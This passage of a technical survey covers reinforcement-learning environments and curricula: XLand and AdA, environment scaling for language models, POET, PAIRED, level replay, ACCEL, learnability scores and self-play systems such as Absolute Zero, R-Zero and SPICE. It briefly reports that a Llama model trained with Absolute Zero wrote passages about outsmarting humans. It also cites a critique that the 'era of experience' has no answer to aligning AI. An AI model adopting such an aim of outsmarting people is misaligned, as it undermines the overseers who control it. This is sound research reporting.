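XLand's tasks can include one or two other players, so it isn't clean evidence of what an agent can learn alone. Stooke and colleagues define a task as a world, a set of goals and the policies of the other players. They added the best agent from each generation to the pool of players that later generations faced, much as AlphaStar's league did. The opponents became stronger during training, and the final agent's lead over the comparison players was largest in the more competitive games.

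A later DeepMind agent, AdA, provides a better test because one version trained entirely on single-player tasks. Its developers added rules to XLand about what happens when objects meet (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish and leave a purple cube. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment. It gets several attempts at each task and remembers the earlier ones, but its network doesn't change during a test.

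AdA trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks. It did better with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 unseen tasks, and on 30 hand-designed tasks it improved about as quickly as human players. One task that humans solved and AdA didn't involved using one object as a tool to move another, which is fairly basic but almost never happens in XLand, even across billions of tasks.

The developers compared this pool with one of 200 million tasks. The larger pool led to better scores on unseen tasks, especially for a larger network. It contained 125 times as many tasks, but its variety grew by less than that, because the tasks combined 12.5 times as many worlds with ten times as many games. The developers also found that simple tasks limited what a larger network could gain, and they suggested adding other agents as a source of unlimited complexity.

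### Varying the environments of language models

"Environment scaling" can mean collecting more attempts in the same environment, adding tasks under the same rules, or building worlds with different rules (*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, 2026).

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, varied the number of environments directly. They built 400 by hand, each with one program that generates problems and another that checks the answers. In one, the model has to sort a list of numbers without running code, and harder problems have longer lists. Others ask for integrals or Sudoku solutions. Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 environments for testing and trained four language models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. Each increase improved accuracy on the 50 unseen environments. More data can't explain the improvement, because even one environment can generate unlimited problems.

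They then used all 400 environments to train a small model that had stopped improving on a set of about 136,000 problems. Its average score on six tests of mathematics, coding and logic rose by 3.37 percentage points. Further training on the old problems used more than three times the computation and raised the score by only 0.49 points. Variety doesn't explain all of this gain, since the new environments also became harder as the model improved. In a separate comparison across 256 environments, models did worse when the range of difficulty stayed fixed.

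In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for language models that use software tools. AI agents built 1,978 environments, each consisting of a database and tools for working with it. The average score on four kinds of task rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with all 1,978. Part of that gain may come from having any such training at all, but scores also jumped between 10 and 100 environments and again between 100 and 500. Environments beyond the first 500 helped less.

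The number of environments is a poor guide to their value. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports better results in multi-step tool use with 85 environments than other methods achieved with far more. Developers usually measure variety by comparing topics or the wording of tasks. According to *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026), these comparisons may not capture the abilities a model learns. For example, a flight-booking site and a hotel-booking site may look different but require the same steps.

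He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tried to measure what each kind of variety is worth. They increased one at a time and fitted the results to the curve

$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty$$

L is the negative logarithm of the success rate on test tasks, so it is zero for a model that always succeeds. D is the quantity they increased, K is a constant, and L∞ is the loss that would remain no matter how large D became. A larger α means the loss falls faster as D grows. Doubling D multiplies the reducible part of the loss by 2^(−α), which gives the last column of the table.

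| What doubles | Example of an addition | α | Cut in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds | A software project or website that is new to the model | 0.44 | 26% |
| Structures within a world | A coding tool that remembers earlier commands | 0.28 | 18% |
| Tasks | A new problem in an existing environment | 0.24–0.27 | 15–17% |
| Attempts | Another try at the same task | 0.11 | 7% |

He et al. found the same thing in a simpler comparison. They trained models to fix software in 64 environments, which were either 64 variants of one project or eight variants each of eight projects. With the same computation, models trained on eight projects had a success rate of 26.1% on unseen projects, compared with 18.0% for models trained on one. Adding tasks barely helped when there were few environments. The models were fairly small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so the exact values may not hold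 for the largest models.

Training in one world is sometimes enough for a model to do well in others. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) describes language models that practised looking up facts in a single fictional universe. They did about as well in a newly generated universe of the same size, and only slightly worse in one ten times larger. These results differ from those of the Procgen agents that played levels in a fixed order, perhaps because language models already have broad knowledge before this training begins.

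Too much variety may also make it harder for an agent to learn new tasks. Most studies test an agent after its training has stopped, but *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) examines agents that keep learning as the kinds of task change. A small amount of variety helped them learn the new tasks, while a large amount hindered them. If this holds more widely, broad training could produce a system that can handle many tasks at once but has more trouble learning new ones.

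These language-model experiments show that a lone learner can acquire skills that transfer to unseen environments. None of them used rivals, so they don't show whether the learner would have gained more from an opponent that adapts.

### Why companies buy environments

Companies have started paying for environments because a fixed set of problems stops being useful once a model can solve them, and because practice on real systems is slow and risky. A model learning to manage bank accounts shouldn't practise on real customers' accounts. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) notes that building realistic substitutes by hand takes a lot of resources and covers only a limited range of situations. In September 2025, The Information reported that leaders at Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following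 year.

He et al. estimate that automatically generating an environment costs about $4 and generating a task about 18 cents. A new structure and a new task help about equally, so tasks are usually the better buy. New worlds help most and are worth buying first as long as each costs less than about $40, but He et al. think a software project with working tests and a reliable checker probably costs more than that.

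Zeng and colleagues tried having the leading language models of the time write their environments, but struggled to get clear instructions, varied problems and checkers that handled every form of answer. They concluded that writing all 400 by hand was worth the effort.

### Text as an environment

Human text is probably the most varied environment any of these systems has trained on. A model needs different knowledge to predict the next word in a chess commentary, a tax guide and a murder mystery. Text is also highly structured. The end of a proof, for example, depends on its beginning. On one reading, language models show that a lone learner in a broad, fixed environment can acquire very general abilities.

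On the other reading, the credit belongs to the people who wrote the text. Evans and colleagues emphasise the knowledge those people accumulated. Ngo likewise told Filan that people underrate cultural evolution, in which intelligence is spread across many individuals. Predicting a conversation or an argument also requires some understanding of what the people in it know and want.

The success of language models doesn't favor either reading, because both describe the training accurately. To test whether content from other minds is special, researchers could train identical networks on equal amounts of human text and of data that no mind produced, such as weather records and video of landscapes. They could then teach both networks puzzles in an invented notation. If the text-trained network learned much faster, that would support the second reading. But its advantage might come only from practice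 with symbols, which both text and the puzzles use, so a third network should train on the output of randomly generated computer programs. If it did as well as the text-trained network, structure would be enough without human authors.

Researchers could also train a model on the same amount of text but include only reference works and computer code, with no conversations, arguments or stories. If the model reasoned just as well about unfamiliar problems, the people who wrote the text would matter mainly because they had recorded facts about the world. If its reasoning got much worse, practice at predicting other minds would look more important.

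A separate question is whether learners need adapting agents to keep the difficulty rising. In the poker experiment, self-play worked better than training against fixed opponents. But the environments in RLVE also became harder as the model improved, using only a simple rule that raised the difficulty after enough correct answers. A fair test would give both methods the same amount of computation and compare the results on tasks that neither had used in training.

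### The Era of Experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025) that human data will not be enough. They expect future agents to learn mainly from interacting with the world over long periods, rather than from short exchanges with people. These agents would do more than converse, and they would be rewarded for the measurable consequences of their actions. For example, the reward for an agent that helps someone get fit might depend on the person's heart rate and sleep rather than on a human judge's opinion of its advice.

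TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* recounts how Silver and Sutton divide recent AI into three eras. AlphaGo belongs to the era of simulation, and GPT-3 began the era of human data. They date the era of experience from 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof practised proving theorems with software that checks every step. It had no opponent, so it illustrates how much a learner can gain from a fixed environment as rich as mathematics.

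Byrnes, who had blamed GPT-3's limits on its architecture, replied to Silver and Sutton in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful future AI may have more in common with MuZero than with language models. But he strongly disagrees with their view that they already know, at least in outline, how to make such systems follow human commands or care about human welfare.

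The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* questions the contrast between human data and experience. Language is static data when a model imitates a fixed collection of text, but it is part of an agent's experience when someone explains something to the agent or disagrees with it. An agent that learned from such experience would therefore still be learning from other minds.

The post also objects that Silver and Sutton leave the choice of rewards largely unexplained. They propose that a high-level goal, set with some human guidance, should determine how the agent combines measurements into a reward. But they don't explain which measurements should count, or how to judge progress when two of them conflict, such as when the fitness agent's user sleeps less but has a healthier heart rate.

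Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake".

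## Algorithms that choose the next environment

In RLVE, Zeng and colleagues decided in advance what makes each problem harder, such as the length of a list to sort. No single setting like this controls the difficulty of a maze, which depends on how the walls fit together and on what the learner can already do. Walls placed at random rarely form anything like a maze. Researchers have therefore looked for algorithms that search a huge space of possible environments for the ones that will most improve the current learner.

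Jürgen Schmidhuber described an early version of this aim in a 2013 paper on *PowerPlay*. The system searches for pairs of a new task and a change to its own program, trying simple ones first. It accepts a pair only if the old program cannot solve the new task and the changed program can solve it and every earlier task. Each accepted pair therefore adds a skill without losing any, although nothing ensures that the skill is useful. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes PowerPlay as a forerunner of language models that set and solve their own tasks.

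In 2019, Jeff Clune set out a broader plan for *AI-generating algorithms*, which would learn to produce general AI by themselves, much as evolution produced human minds. Most researchers instead build the components of intelligence by hand and hope to combine them later. Clune's algorithms would search for network designs and learning methods, and would also generate training environments.

### POET's obstacle courses

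Clune was also a senior author of *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), an attempt to generate environments. In it, Wang, Lehman and colleagues argue that competition in a fixed game isn't enough. However long two programs play Go, they won't learn to write poetry or invent mathematics from it, so the environment has to change too, and eventually the reward as well.

Their algorithm, POET, generates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. It starts with flat ground and can add stumps, gaps, stairs and rough surfaces. It keeps up to 20 courses at a time, each with its own walker, and repeats three steps:

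1. It copies courses whose walkers score at least 200 and changes the obstacles slightly at random. It keeps a new course only if a walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which rules out courses that are far too hard or too easy, and it gives priority to courses unlike the earlier ones.
2. It trains each walker a little more on its own course.
3. It tries the walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor replaces the resident.

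The third step, transfer, can produce a better walker than further training on the same course. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along on its knees. POET made a copy of this course with small stumps, where the kneeling walker stumbled until it learned to stand up and jump. The standing walker then replaced the kneeling one on the original flat course and eventually scored 349 there, compared with 309 for the kneeling walker after the same amount of training. About half of all attempts to replace a course's walker with one from another course succeeded. When Wang and colleagues turned transfer off, POET solved no course in the hardest of their three classes.

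New walkers also trained directly on courses that POET had generated and solved. On three of these courses, their best scores from five attempts were 18, 40 and 14, although success required 230. The walkers had learned to stop in front of an obstacle, because they lost 100 points if they fell. Walkers trained on a gradual curriculum, with as much computation as POET had used, often solved courses in the easiest of three difficulty classes but fell well short in the other two.

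These comparisons favour POET, because every target was a course it had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. The gradual curriculum also took a random route to each target instead of repeating the sequence of courses that had led POET there. So the experiment shows that POET found good routes, but not that a new walker would need an algorithm running during training to follow them.

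POET needed a lot of computation. Each run took about ten days on 256 processor cores, and the method produced specialists instead of one walker that could handle any course. A follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), reports that the original had trouble balancing creativity with optimisation. The limits of 50 and 300 made sense only for this walker's scoring system, so a more general method would need another way to recognise a useful environment.

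### Three mazes and three designers

Suppose a designer can choose among three mazes, and two learners have already tried each of them.

| Maze | Stronger learner's score | Weaker learner's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Winding | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A designer rewarded only for lowering the weaker learner's score picks the impossible maze, and one rewarded for raising it picks the easy maze. The weaker learner has nothing to learn from either maze. A designer whose reward is the gap between the two learners' scores picks the winding maze, where the stronger learner's score shows that the weaker one could do better.

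The gap is an estimate of the weaker learner's *regret*, the difference between the best achievable return in an environment and what the learner gets there. For a policy π in an environment θ,

$$\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi) = U_\theta(\pi^*_\theta) - U_\theta(\pi)$$

where U is the expected return and π*_θ is the best possible policy for that environment. Regret is zero in the impossible maze because even the best policy fails there.

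*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) used this idea in a method called PAIRED and named the general problem *unsupervised environment design*. Developers supply an environment with some features left open, such as the positions of the walls, and an algorithm sets them to suit the current learner. Researchers call each completed version a *level*.

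PAIRED trains three neural networks together, a designer and two learners called the *protagonist* and the *antagonist*. The designer builds a maze by placing the learner's starting point, then the goal, then one block of wall at a time. Each learner tries the maze several times. The designer's reward is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The antagonist receives the same reward as the designer, and the protagonist receives the negative of it.

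This reward can produce a curriculum because agents score higher when they reach the goal sooner. Suppose the protagonist fails in two mazes, while the antagonist scores 0.9 in the shorter one and 0.6 in the longer one. The designer gets a higher reward for the shorter maze. Once the protagonist can solve that maze, the longer one gives the designer a higher reward.

Dennis and colleagues tested the protagonist on mazes that people had designed. It reached the goal in 40% of trials in a maze called Labyrinth and 18% in a harder one called Maze. Learners trained with a hostile designer succeeded in 10% and 0% of trials, and learners trained on random levels failed every time. Each figure comes from only 50 trials, but training on random levels was clearly not enough for these mazes.

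### What minimax regret guarantees

PAIRED also has a theoretical justification. At an *equilibrium*, no player can earn more by changing only its own behaviour. Dennis and colleagues proved that if training reaches an equilibrium, and the designer and antagonist together are making the best possible response to the protagonist, then the protagonist follows a *minimax regret* policy, which makes its largest regret across all levels as small as possible.

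Minimising the maximum regret differs from maximising the worst score. Suppose the best achievable scores in two mazes are 1.0 and 0.3. Policy A scores 0.9 and 0.2, while policy B scores 0.5 and 0.3. B has the better worst score, 0.3 against 0.2. But A is only 0.1 below the best achievable score in each maze, while B is 0.5 below it in the first, so A is the better policy under minimax regret. If success and failure are clearly distinct and some policy can succeed in every solvable level, a minimax regret policy will too.

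In practice, training may never reach an equilibrium. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) think PAIRED is unlikely to reach one, because neural networks control both sides and the usual convergence results don't apply to such games. Regret also depends on the best possible policy, which nobody knows for a new maze. PAIRED uses the antagonist as a substitute, so it can't distinguish a solvable maze that neither learner solves from an impossible one. The designer also learns slowly, because it places many blocks before it gets a single reward and can't easily tell which of them mattered.

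### Replaying and editing levels

In *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020), an ordinary program generates random levels and the algorithm only selects which ones the learner should play again, so there is no need to train a designer.

The method, PLR, scores a level by how wrong the learner's predictions of its future reward were, using the same kind of error that trained TD-Gammon. When a learner has mastered a level, it correctly predicts success. When a level is far too hard, it soon learns to predict failure, also correctly. The errors tend to be largest in levels that it sometimes solves. The probability of replaying level i is

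$$P(i) = (1-\rho)\,P_S(i) + \rho\,P_C(i)$$

P_S favours levels with high scores, and P_C favours levels the learner hasn't played for a long time, whose scores may be out of date. The constant ρ sets the balance between them. On the Procgen games, ρ was 0.1 and P_S depended so strongly on rank that the top level received about 90% of the replays. It stayed on top until the learner's predictions improved and another level took its place.

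Jiang and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games and tested them on new ones. Agents trained with PLR scored 28% more on average than agents that practised all levels equally often. The gain rose to 76% when PLR was combined with a method that alters the images the agent sees. An older rule, which favours levels where the agent's results have recently been changing fastest, raised scores by only 3%. In a separate maze task, agents trained with PLR on 6,000 levels did better than agents trained on levels chosen at random from about 4 billion. PLR gradually moved from easier levels to harder ones, although it was given no information about difficulty.

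Jiang and others later showed that PLR can also lead to a minimax regret policy at equilibrium, if it scores levels by estimated regret and trains the agent only on replayed levels, using new random levels only as tests. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports that this version, which simply filters random levels, outperformed PAIRED, which trains a network to design them.

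But PLR can select only from the levels its generator produces, and as a learner improves, fewer random levels are complex enough to challenge it. Parker-Holder and colleagues therefore developed ACCEL, which combines PLR with small random changes like POET's. ACCEL starts with empty rooms. After the learner has practised in a level, ACCEL adds or removes a few blocks or moves the goal, then tests the learner in the edited version. If the estimated regret is high, ACCEL adds the edited level to the collection and may edit it again later. This works if similar levels have similar regret. Even a small edit can require new behaviour, for example when a single block closes the path the learner used to take.

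Parker-Holder and colleagues tested the trained agents in mazes of 51 × 51 squares, far larger than any in training. ACCEL's agents succeeded 53% of the time and PLR's 25%, while agents trained with the other methods failed. The successful agents roughly kept to the left-hand wall. ACCEL also trained a single walker on terrain like POET's, with less than 1% of the experience POET had used. This walker solved 12% of a varied set of extremely hard courses, compared with 1% for PLR's. But this generalist rarely completed courses that POET's specialists had solved.

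| Method | Source of new environments | What decides which ones to use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| POET | Random changes to existing courses | Fixed score limits and novelty | A specialist for each course |
| PAIRED | A trained designer | Gap between two learners | One general learner |
| PLR | A random generator | Prediction errors | One general learner |
| ACCEL | Random changes to useful levels | Estimated regret | One general learner |

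### When high regret teaches nothing

Even with a perfect measure of regret, an algorithm can keep choosing environments where the agent can't improve. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze with the goal at one end of the crossbar. The agent can't see which end, so it can only guess. It earns +1 for choosing correctly and −1 otherwise, which averages 0. A policy that happened to go to the correct end of that maze would earn 1, so regret stays at 1 however long the agent trains.

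Suppose the algorithm can also choose ordinary mazes, where the highest possible reward is 0.9. Regret there can't exceed 0.9, so an algorithm that looks for the highest regret keeps choosing T-mazes. The agent then gets almost no practice in the mazes where it could still improve. Its policy satisfies the minimax regret guarantee, because its largest regret can't be any smaller, but it may be useless in most levels.

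Beukman and colleagues confirmed this in experiments that used exact regret. In one experiment, an agent had to pull the right one of 64 levers. It could see which was right in some levels but had to guess in others, where the reward was ten times larger. Regret-based training concentrated on the guessing levels, and afterwards the agent failed even when it could see the answer. They propose setting aside levels once the agent's regret there can't fall any further, then repeating the process on levels the agent can tell apart from those. The agent keeps its earlier behaviour in the first group, which preserves the original guarantee.

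They designed these tests to produce the problem, and they acknowledge that it had caused little trouble in most earlier benchmarks. One reason is that the earlier methods measured regret too imprecisely to consistently pick the levels with the highest regret.

### A simpler score

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, examined how imprecise those measurements were. They used a simulated robot that navigates around obstacles with a laser range sensor. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly by success rate from never solved to always solved, and calculated two common estimates of regret for each. One estimate did not correlate with how much the robot could learn from a level, and rose slightly with the robot's success rate. The other was a little better, but so noisy that it often favoured levels the robot had already mastered. Both rely on the robot's predictions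 of future reward, which are probably poor when it sees only a small part of its surroundings.

They replaced these estimates with *learnability*, a score that needs only the learner's success rate p:

$$\text{learnability} = p(1-p)$$

In the score p(1 − p), p is the learner's chance of a success it can learn from, and 1 − p is its room to improve. The score is zero for levels the learner always or never solves and peaks at 0.25 for levels it solves half the time. It is also the variance of a success-or-failure outcome, so it measures how inconsistent the learner is.

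If the weaker learner's scores in the three mazes are success rates, learnability is 0 in the easy and impossible mazes and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in the winding one. Regret is also highest in the winding maze, but calculating learnability doesn't require the stronger learner. In a maze that the stronger learner always solves and the weaker one never does, regret is 1.0, the highest possible, but learnability is 0. A learner that never reaches the goal gets no reward to reinforce, so it may do better to practise on something else first.

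Rutherford and colleagues' method regularly tests the learner on thousands of random levels and keeps those with the highest learnability. The learner then trains on a mixture of these and new random levels. To compare methods, they generated 10,000 random solvable levels and scored each agent on the levels where it did worst. Their method beat PLR and ACCEL on this test. With a single robot, all the methods had similar average success rates across all levels, so choosing better training levels mainly helped with difficult cases. With four robots sharing the space, the new method clearly outperformed training on random levels, but the earlier methods did not.

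This is good evidence against the usual estimates of regret, but not against regret itself. In the single-robot task, Rutherford and colleagues also tried a score close to true regret. It did as well as learnability when they used only levels they knew to be solvable, but badly when they allowed impossible levels, because the score didn't distinguish those from levels that were merely hard.

Learnability has limits too, since Rutherford and colleagues designed it for tasks that end in success or failure, in worlds without randomness. Their method also relies on a random generator, so it has trouble when useful levels are extremely rare. Learnability doesn't solve the problem of the T-maze either, because an agent that guesses there succeeds half the time, which gives the level the highest possible score although there is nothing to learn.

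### Theory and results since 2025

Monette and colleagues addressed the lack of any assurance that training will reach an equilibrium. They replaced the designer network with a list of probabilities, one for each level in a fixed collection. In simplified form, training looks for a solution to

$$\min_x \max_y \left[\sum_i y_i\, s_i(x) + \alpha H(y)\right]$$

Here x is the learner's policy, s_i(x) is its regret in level i, and y_i is the probability of choosing that level. The learner is trained to make the total small, while the probabilities are adjusted to make it large. H(y) is the *entropy* of the probabilities, which is higher when they are spread more evenly, and α sets its weight in the total. Without the entropy term, all the probability could end up on one level. For the three mazes, with α at 0.2, the probabilities that maximize the total are 91% for the winding maze and 4.5% for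 each of the others.

Monette and colleagues proved that if the probabilities of choosing each level adjust much faster than the learner does, training finds a point where neither side can gain much from a small change. This is a stronger practical guarantee than PAIRED's, but it applies only to a finite list of levels and doesn't rule out a much better policy elsewhere. The version they tested dropped some of the proof's assumptions because it performed better without them, and it beat earlier methods in two of three environments. They also extended learnability beyond tasks that end in success or failure by using the variance of the learner's returns, but their proof doesn't cover this score.

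In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) returned to training a designer. They found that existing estimates of regret miss difficult levels, and that larger environments make it harder to work out which of the designer's choices helped. Their method gives the designer more frequent rewards and uses a new estimate of regret. It consistently outperformed existing methods, especially in larger environments, where filtering random levels is least promising.

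A level can also be valuable because training on it helps with other levels. *TRACED* (2025) estimates this benefit from how regret changes across levels during training, and gives priority to difficult levels that also help with others. POET could discover such benefits only by testing walkers on one another's courses. *TRACED*'s estimate of regret also includes a learned model's error in predicting what will happen next in a level. Both additions improved results.

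Choosing levels in response to the learner makes training less stable. Any reinforcement learner changes its own training data, because a new policy leads to new situations. According to *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026), an adaptive curriculum adds a second source of change, since the mixture of levels also shifts. The learner's behaviour affects which levels come next, and those levels then change its behaviour. Opponents that learn cause a similar instability.

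Work on language models also uses these ideas. Li and colleagues list adjusting difficulty to the agent as one of three main ways environments for language-model agents now change during training. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels using the score p(1 − p), citing the findings of Rutherford and colleagues.

### An adaptive designer in a space drawn by people

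PAIRED's designer is an agent because it observes a half-built maze, places blocks and learns from reward. The protagonist encounters only the walls, so it practises alone, but it still faces the adaptive difficulty that Leibo and colleagues sought from other agents. PLR also provides adaptive difficulty, using a fixed formula instead of a designer agent.

A designer also has more power than an opponent in Go, because it can make the task impossible before the learner starts. For example, a designer that controls the walls can block off the goal. Its reward therefore has to favour challenges the learner can meet.

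But people still decide what these algorithms can build. PAIRED's designer can move walls, but it can't add a locked door or a second floor. POET limits the size of gaps and stumps, so its courses can eventually reach a maximum difficulty, as Wang and colleagues point out. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) extends environment design to combinations of tasks and levels, but it too needs a description of the environment with adjustable settings. People also wrote the scoring rules, which the algorithms that design mazes and courses can't change. Wang and colleagues suggest generating reward functions along with the courses, which would give the algorithm much more freedom but make its scores harder to trust.

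Liu and colleagues criticise the classical methods because they search small, fixed spaces. In their own system, a language model writes each environment as a program and receives a higher reward when a hint makes a large difference to the solver's results. That difference is another way to estimate regret.

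## Language models that set their own problems

A language model can write any problem that can be expressed in words or code, so it has far more choice than PAIRED's maze designer had. But it can also write a question with no answer, or attach a wrong answer to a good question, and a solver that learns from wrong answers may get worse. Much of the research on self-made problems is therefore about where the correct answers come from.

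These systems use *asymmetric self-play*, in which one copy of a model, the *proposer*, sets tasks and another, the *solver*, attempts them. A *verifier*, usually a program, works out the right answer or checks the solver's answer. The solver earns reward for correct answers, and the proposer earns it for setting tasks of suitable difficulty.

### Alice and Bob

The idea is older than its use with language models. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) gave one agent two policies, Alice and Bob. Alice moves around an environment, changes some things and stops. In one version, Bob then has to put everything back, which works only where actions can be undone. In the other, Bob starts from the same position as Alice and has to reach the state that Alice reached. This task is always possible because Alice has just completed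 it.

If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are

$$R_A = \gamma \max(0,\, t_B - t_A), \qquad R_B = -\gamma\, t_B$$

where γ only sets the scale. If Bob fails, t_B is all the time that was left. Suppose an episode lasts 80 steps and γ is 1. Alice earns 70 for a five-step task that Bob fails (75 − 5), but only 40 for a 20-step task that Bob fails (60 − 20), and nothing for a task that Bob completes just as quickly. The most profitable task is therefore the shortest one Bob can't yet do, and once Bob learns it, Alice has to find another. Sukhbaatar and colleagues showed that in simple, fully predictable worlds, if neither side can improve any further, Bob can get from any state to any other by the fastest route.

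They tried this in a maze with a light switch, a key and a door. In one training run they examined closely, Alice at first touched nothing, then used one object, and later two or three. An Alice that moved at random never used more than one. Practice with Alice helped Bob learn to reach a flag behind the door much faster than an agent that practised only the flag task, though this comparison counts only attempts at that task, not the self-play episodes. The benefit also depended on how closely Alice's tasks resembled the final one. When the light was on at the start of most self-play episodes, copying Alice helped much less, because Bob rarely had to find the switch in the dark.

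### Absolute Zero

Unlike Alice, a language model can set a mathematics problem without showing that it can be solved. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having the model write programs. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output. The proposer writes the program and the input, and running the program in Python produces the output. The proposer can therefore set problems that it couldn't solve itself.

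Take a program that doubles a number and adds 3, so that the input 4 gives 11. It can lead to three kinds of task:

- In *deduction*, the solver sees the program and the 4, and has to predict the 11.
- In *abduction*, the solver sees the program and the 11, and has to find an input that produces it.
- In *induction*, the solver sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the program. Its program must also work on pairs it hasn't seen.

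Abduction, in which the model must find an input that gives a known output, shows best why code suits this method. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly, but recovering them from the product can be extremely hard. Checking a proposed answer is easy, because Python can run the program on it and compare the outputs.

The system accepts a task only if the program runs without error and returns the same output twice. It also rejects programs that use certain packages that could harm the computer. Training began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. After that, the proposer received a few of its own earlier tasks and had to write one that differed from them.

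One language model plays both roles. It attempts each new task several times as the solver, and its success rate p determines its reward as the proposer:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p = 0 \text{ or } p = 1 \\ 1 - p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This reward is highest for tasks that the solver almost never solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A task solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one solved four times in eight earns 0.5. The learnability score p(1 − p) is higher for the second task.

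They trained two seven-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model. One version was specialised in code. The table compares the trained models' average scores on three coding tests and six mathematics tests with those of models trained on problems written by people.

| Starting model | Further training | Human problems | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
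| Ordinary | Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Ordinary | ORZ | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Code | None | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Code | Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Code | AceCoder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Code | PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their best model scored 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best earlier one, but the two were trained from different starting models. When training started from the ordinary model, the 57,000 human problems used for ORZ worked better than self-made ones. When it started from the code model, Absolute Zero had the best average, although human mathematics problems still led to much higher mathematics scores.

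The transfer from code to mathematics is more impressive. Absolute Zero practised only on programs, yet its mathematics scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points, compared with an average of 0.65 for models trained on human coding problems. "Zero data" describes only this last stage of training, since the Qwen models it started from had already learned much mathematics and code from human text. A model's prior knowledge also seems to affect how much it gains. The code models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, while a weaker Llama model improved by only 3.2, less than it did with human problems. The Llama model also occasionally wrote worrying passages about outsmarting humans.

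Training the proposer contributed surprisingly little. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded only the solver, the ordinary model averaged 45.4, a gain of 5.6 points compared with 7.0 in full training. The proposer still changed during this experiment because it shared its network with the solver. Removing the earlier examples from the proposer's instructions lowered the average more, to 43.8, perhaps because the tasks became less varied. Practising only deduction lowered it to 43.3.

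### When no program supplies the answer

Python can't run most questions. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, let the solver vote instead. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the label for training. If m is the share of attempts that give this answer, the proposer's reward, as *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) sets it out, is

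$$r = 1 - 2\left|m - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

A question receives a reward of 1 if half the attempts to answer it agree, and 0 if they all agree. Huang and colleagues found that after three rounds, an eight-billion-parameter model's general reasoning score had risen by 3.81 points, even though the model had practised mathematics.

But if five attempts out of ten make the same mistake, the mistake becomes the label, and training penalises the correct attempts. The proposer's reward makes this more likely because it favours questions the solver is unsure about. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the accuracy of R-Zero's labels fell from 79% to 63%, and that its performance began to decline after three or four rounds.

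SPICE takes its answers from documents. The proposer reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 and writes a question whose answer is in the text. The solver has to answer it without seeing the passage. Given a passage about the sizes and distances of the Sun and Moon, an early proposer asked for the Moon's diameter. A later one invented a planet with perfect solar eclipses, gave the size and distance of its moon, and asked how far away its star was. The solver had to work this out by proportion, but the answer was still a number from the passage.

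Absolute Zero and SPICE both use *grounding*, which means tying self-made tasks to something outside the model. Absolute Zero uses Python, and SPICE uses human documents. In SPICE, people therefore supply much of the content, while the proposer makes the tasks harder over time.

Liu and colleagues ran all three methods on four small models, and SPICE had the highest average each time. The average for a model with four billion parameters rose from 35.8 to 44.9 with SPICE, compared with 40.7 with Absolute Zero and 39.5 with R-Zero. It reached 43.0 when a fixed model eight times its size wrote the questions. In a separate test, removing the documents lowered SPICE's score from 43.9 to 40.7. The proposer and solver both improved during training. An early solver's success rate fell from 55% to 35% as it faced questions from later proposers, while later solvers correctly answered up to 85% of an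 early proposer's questions.

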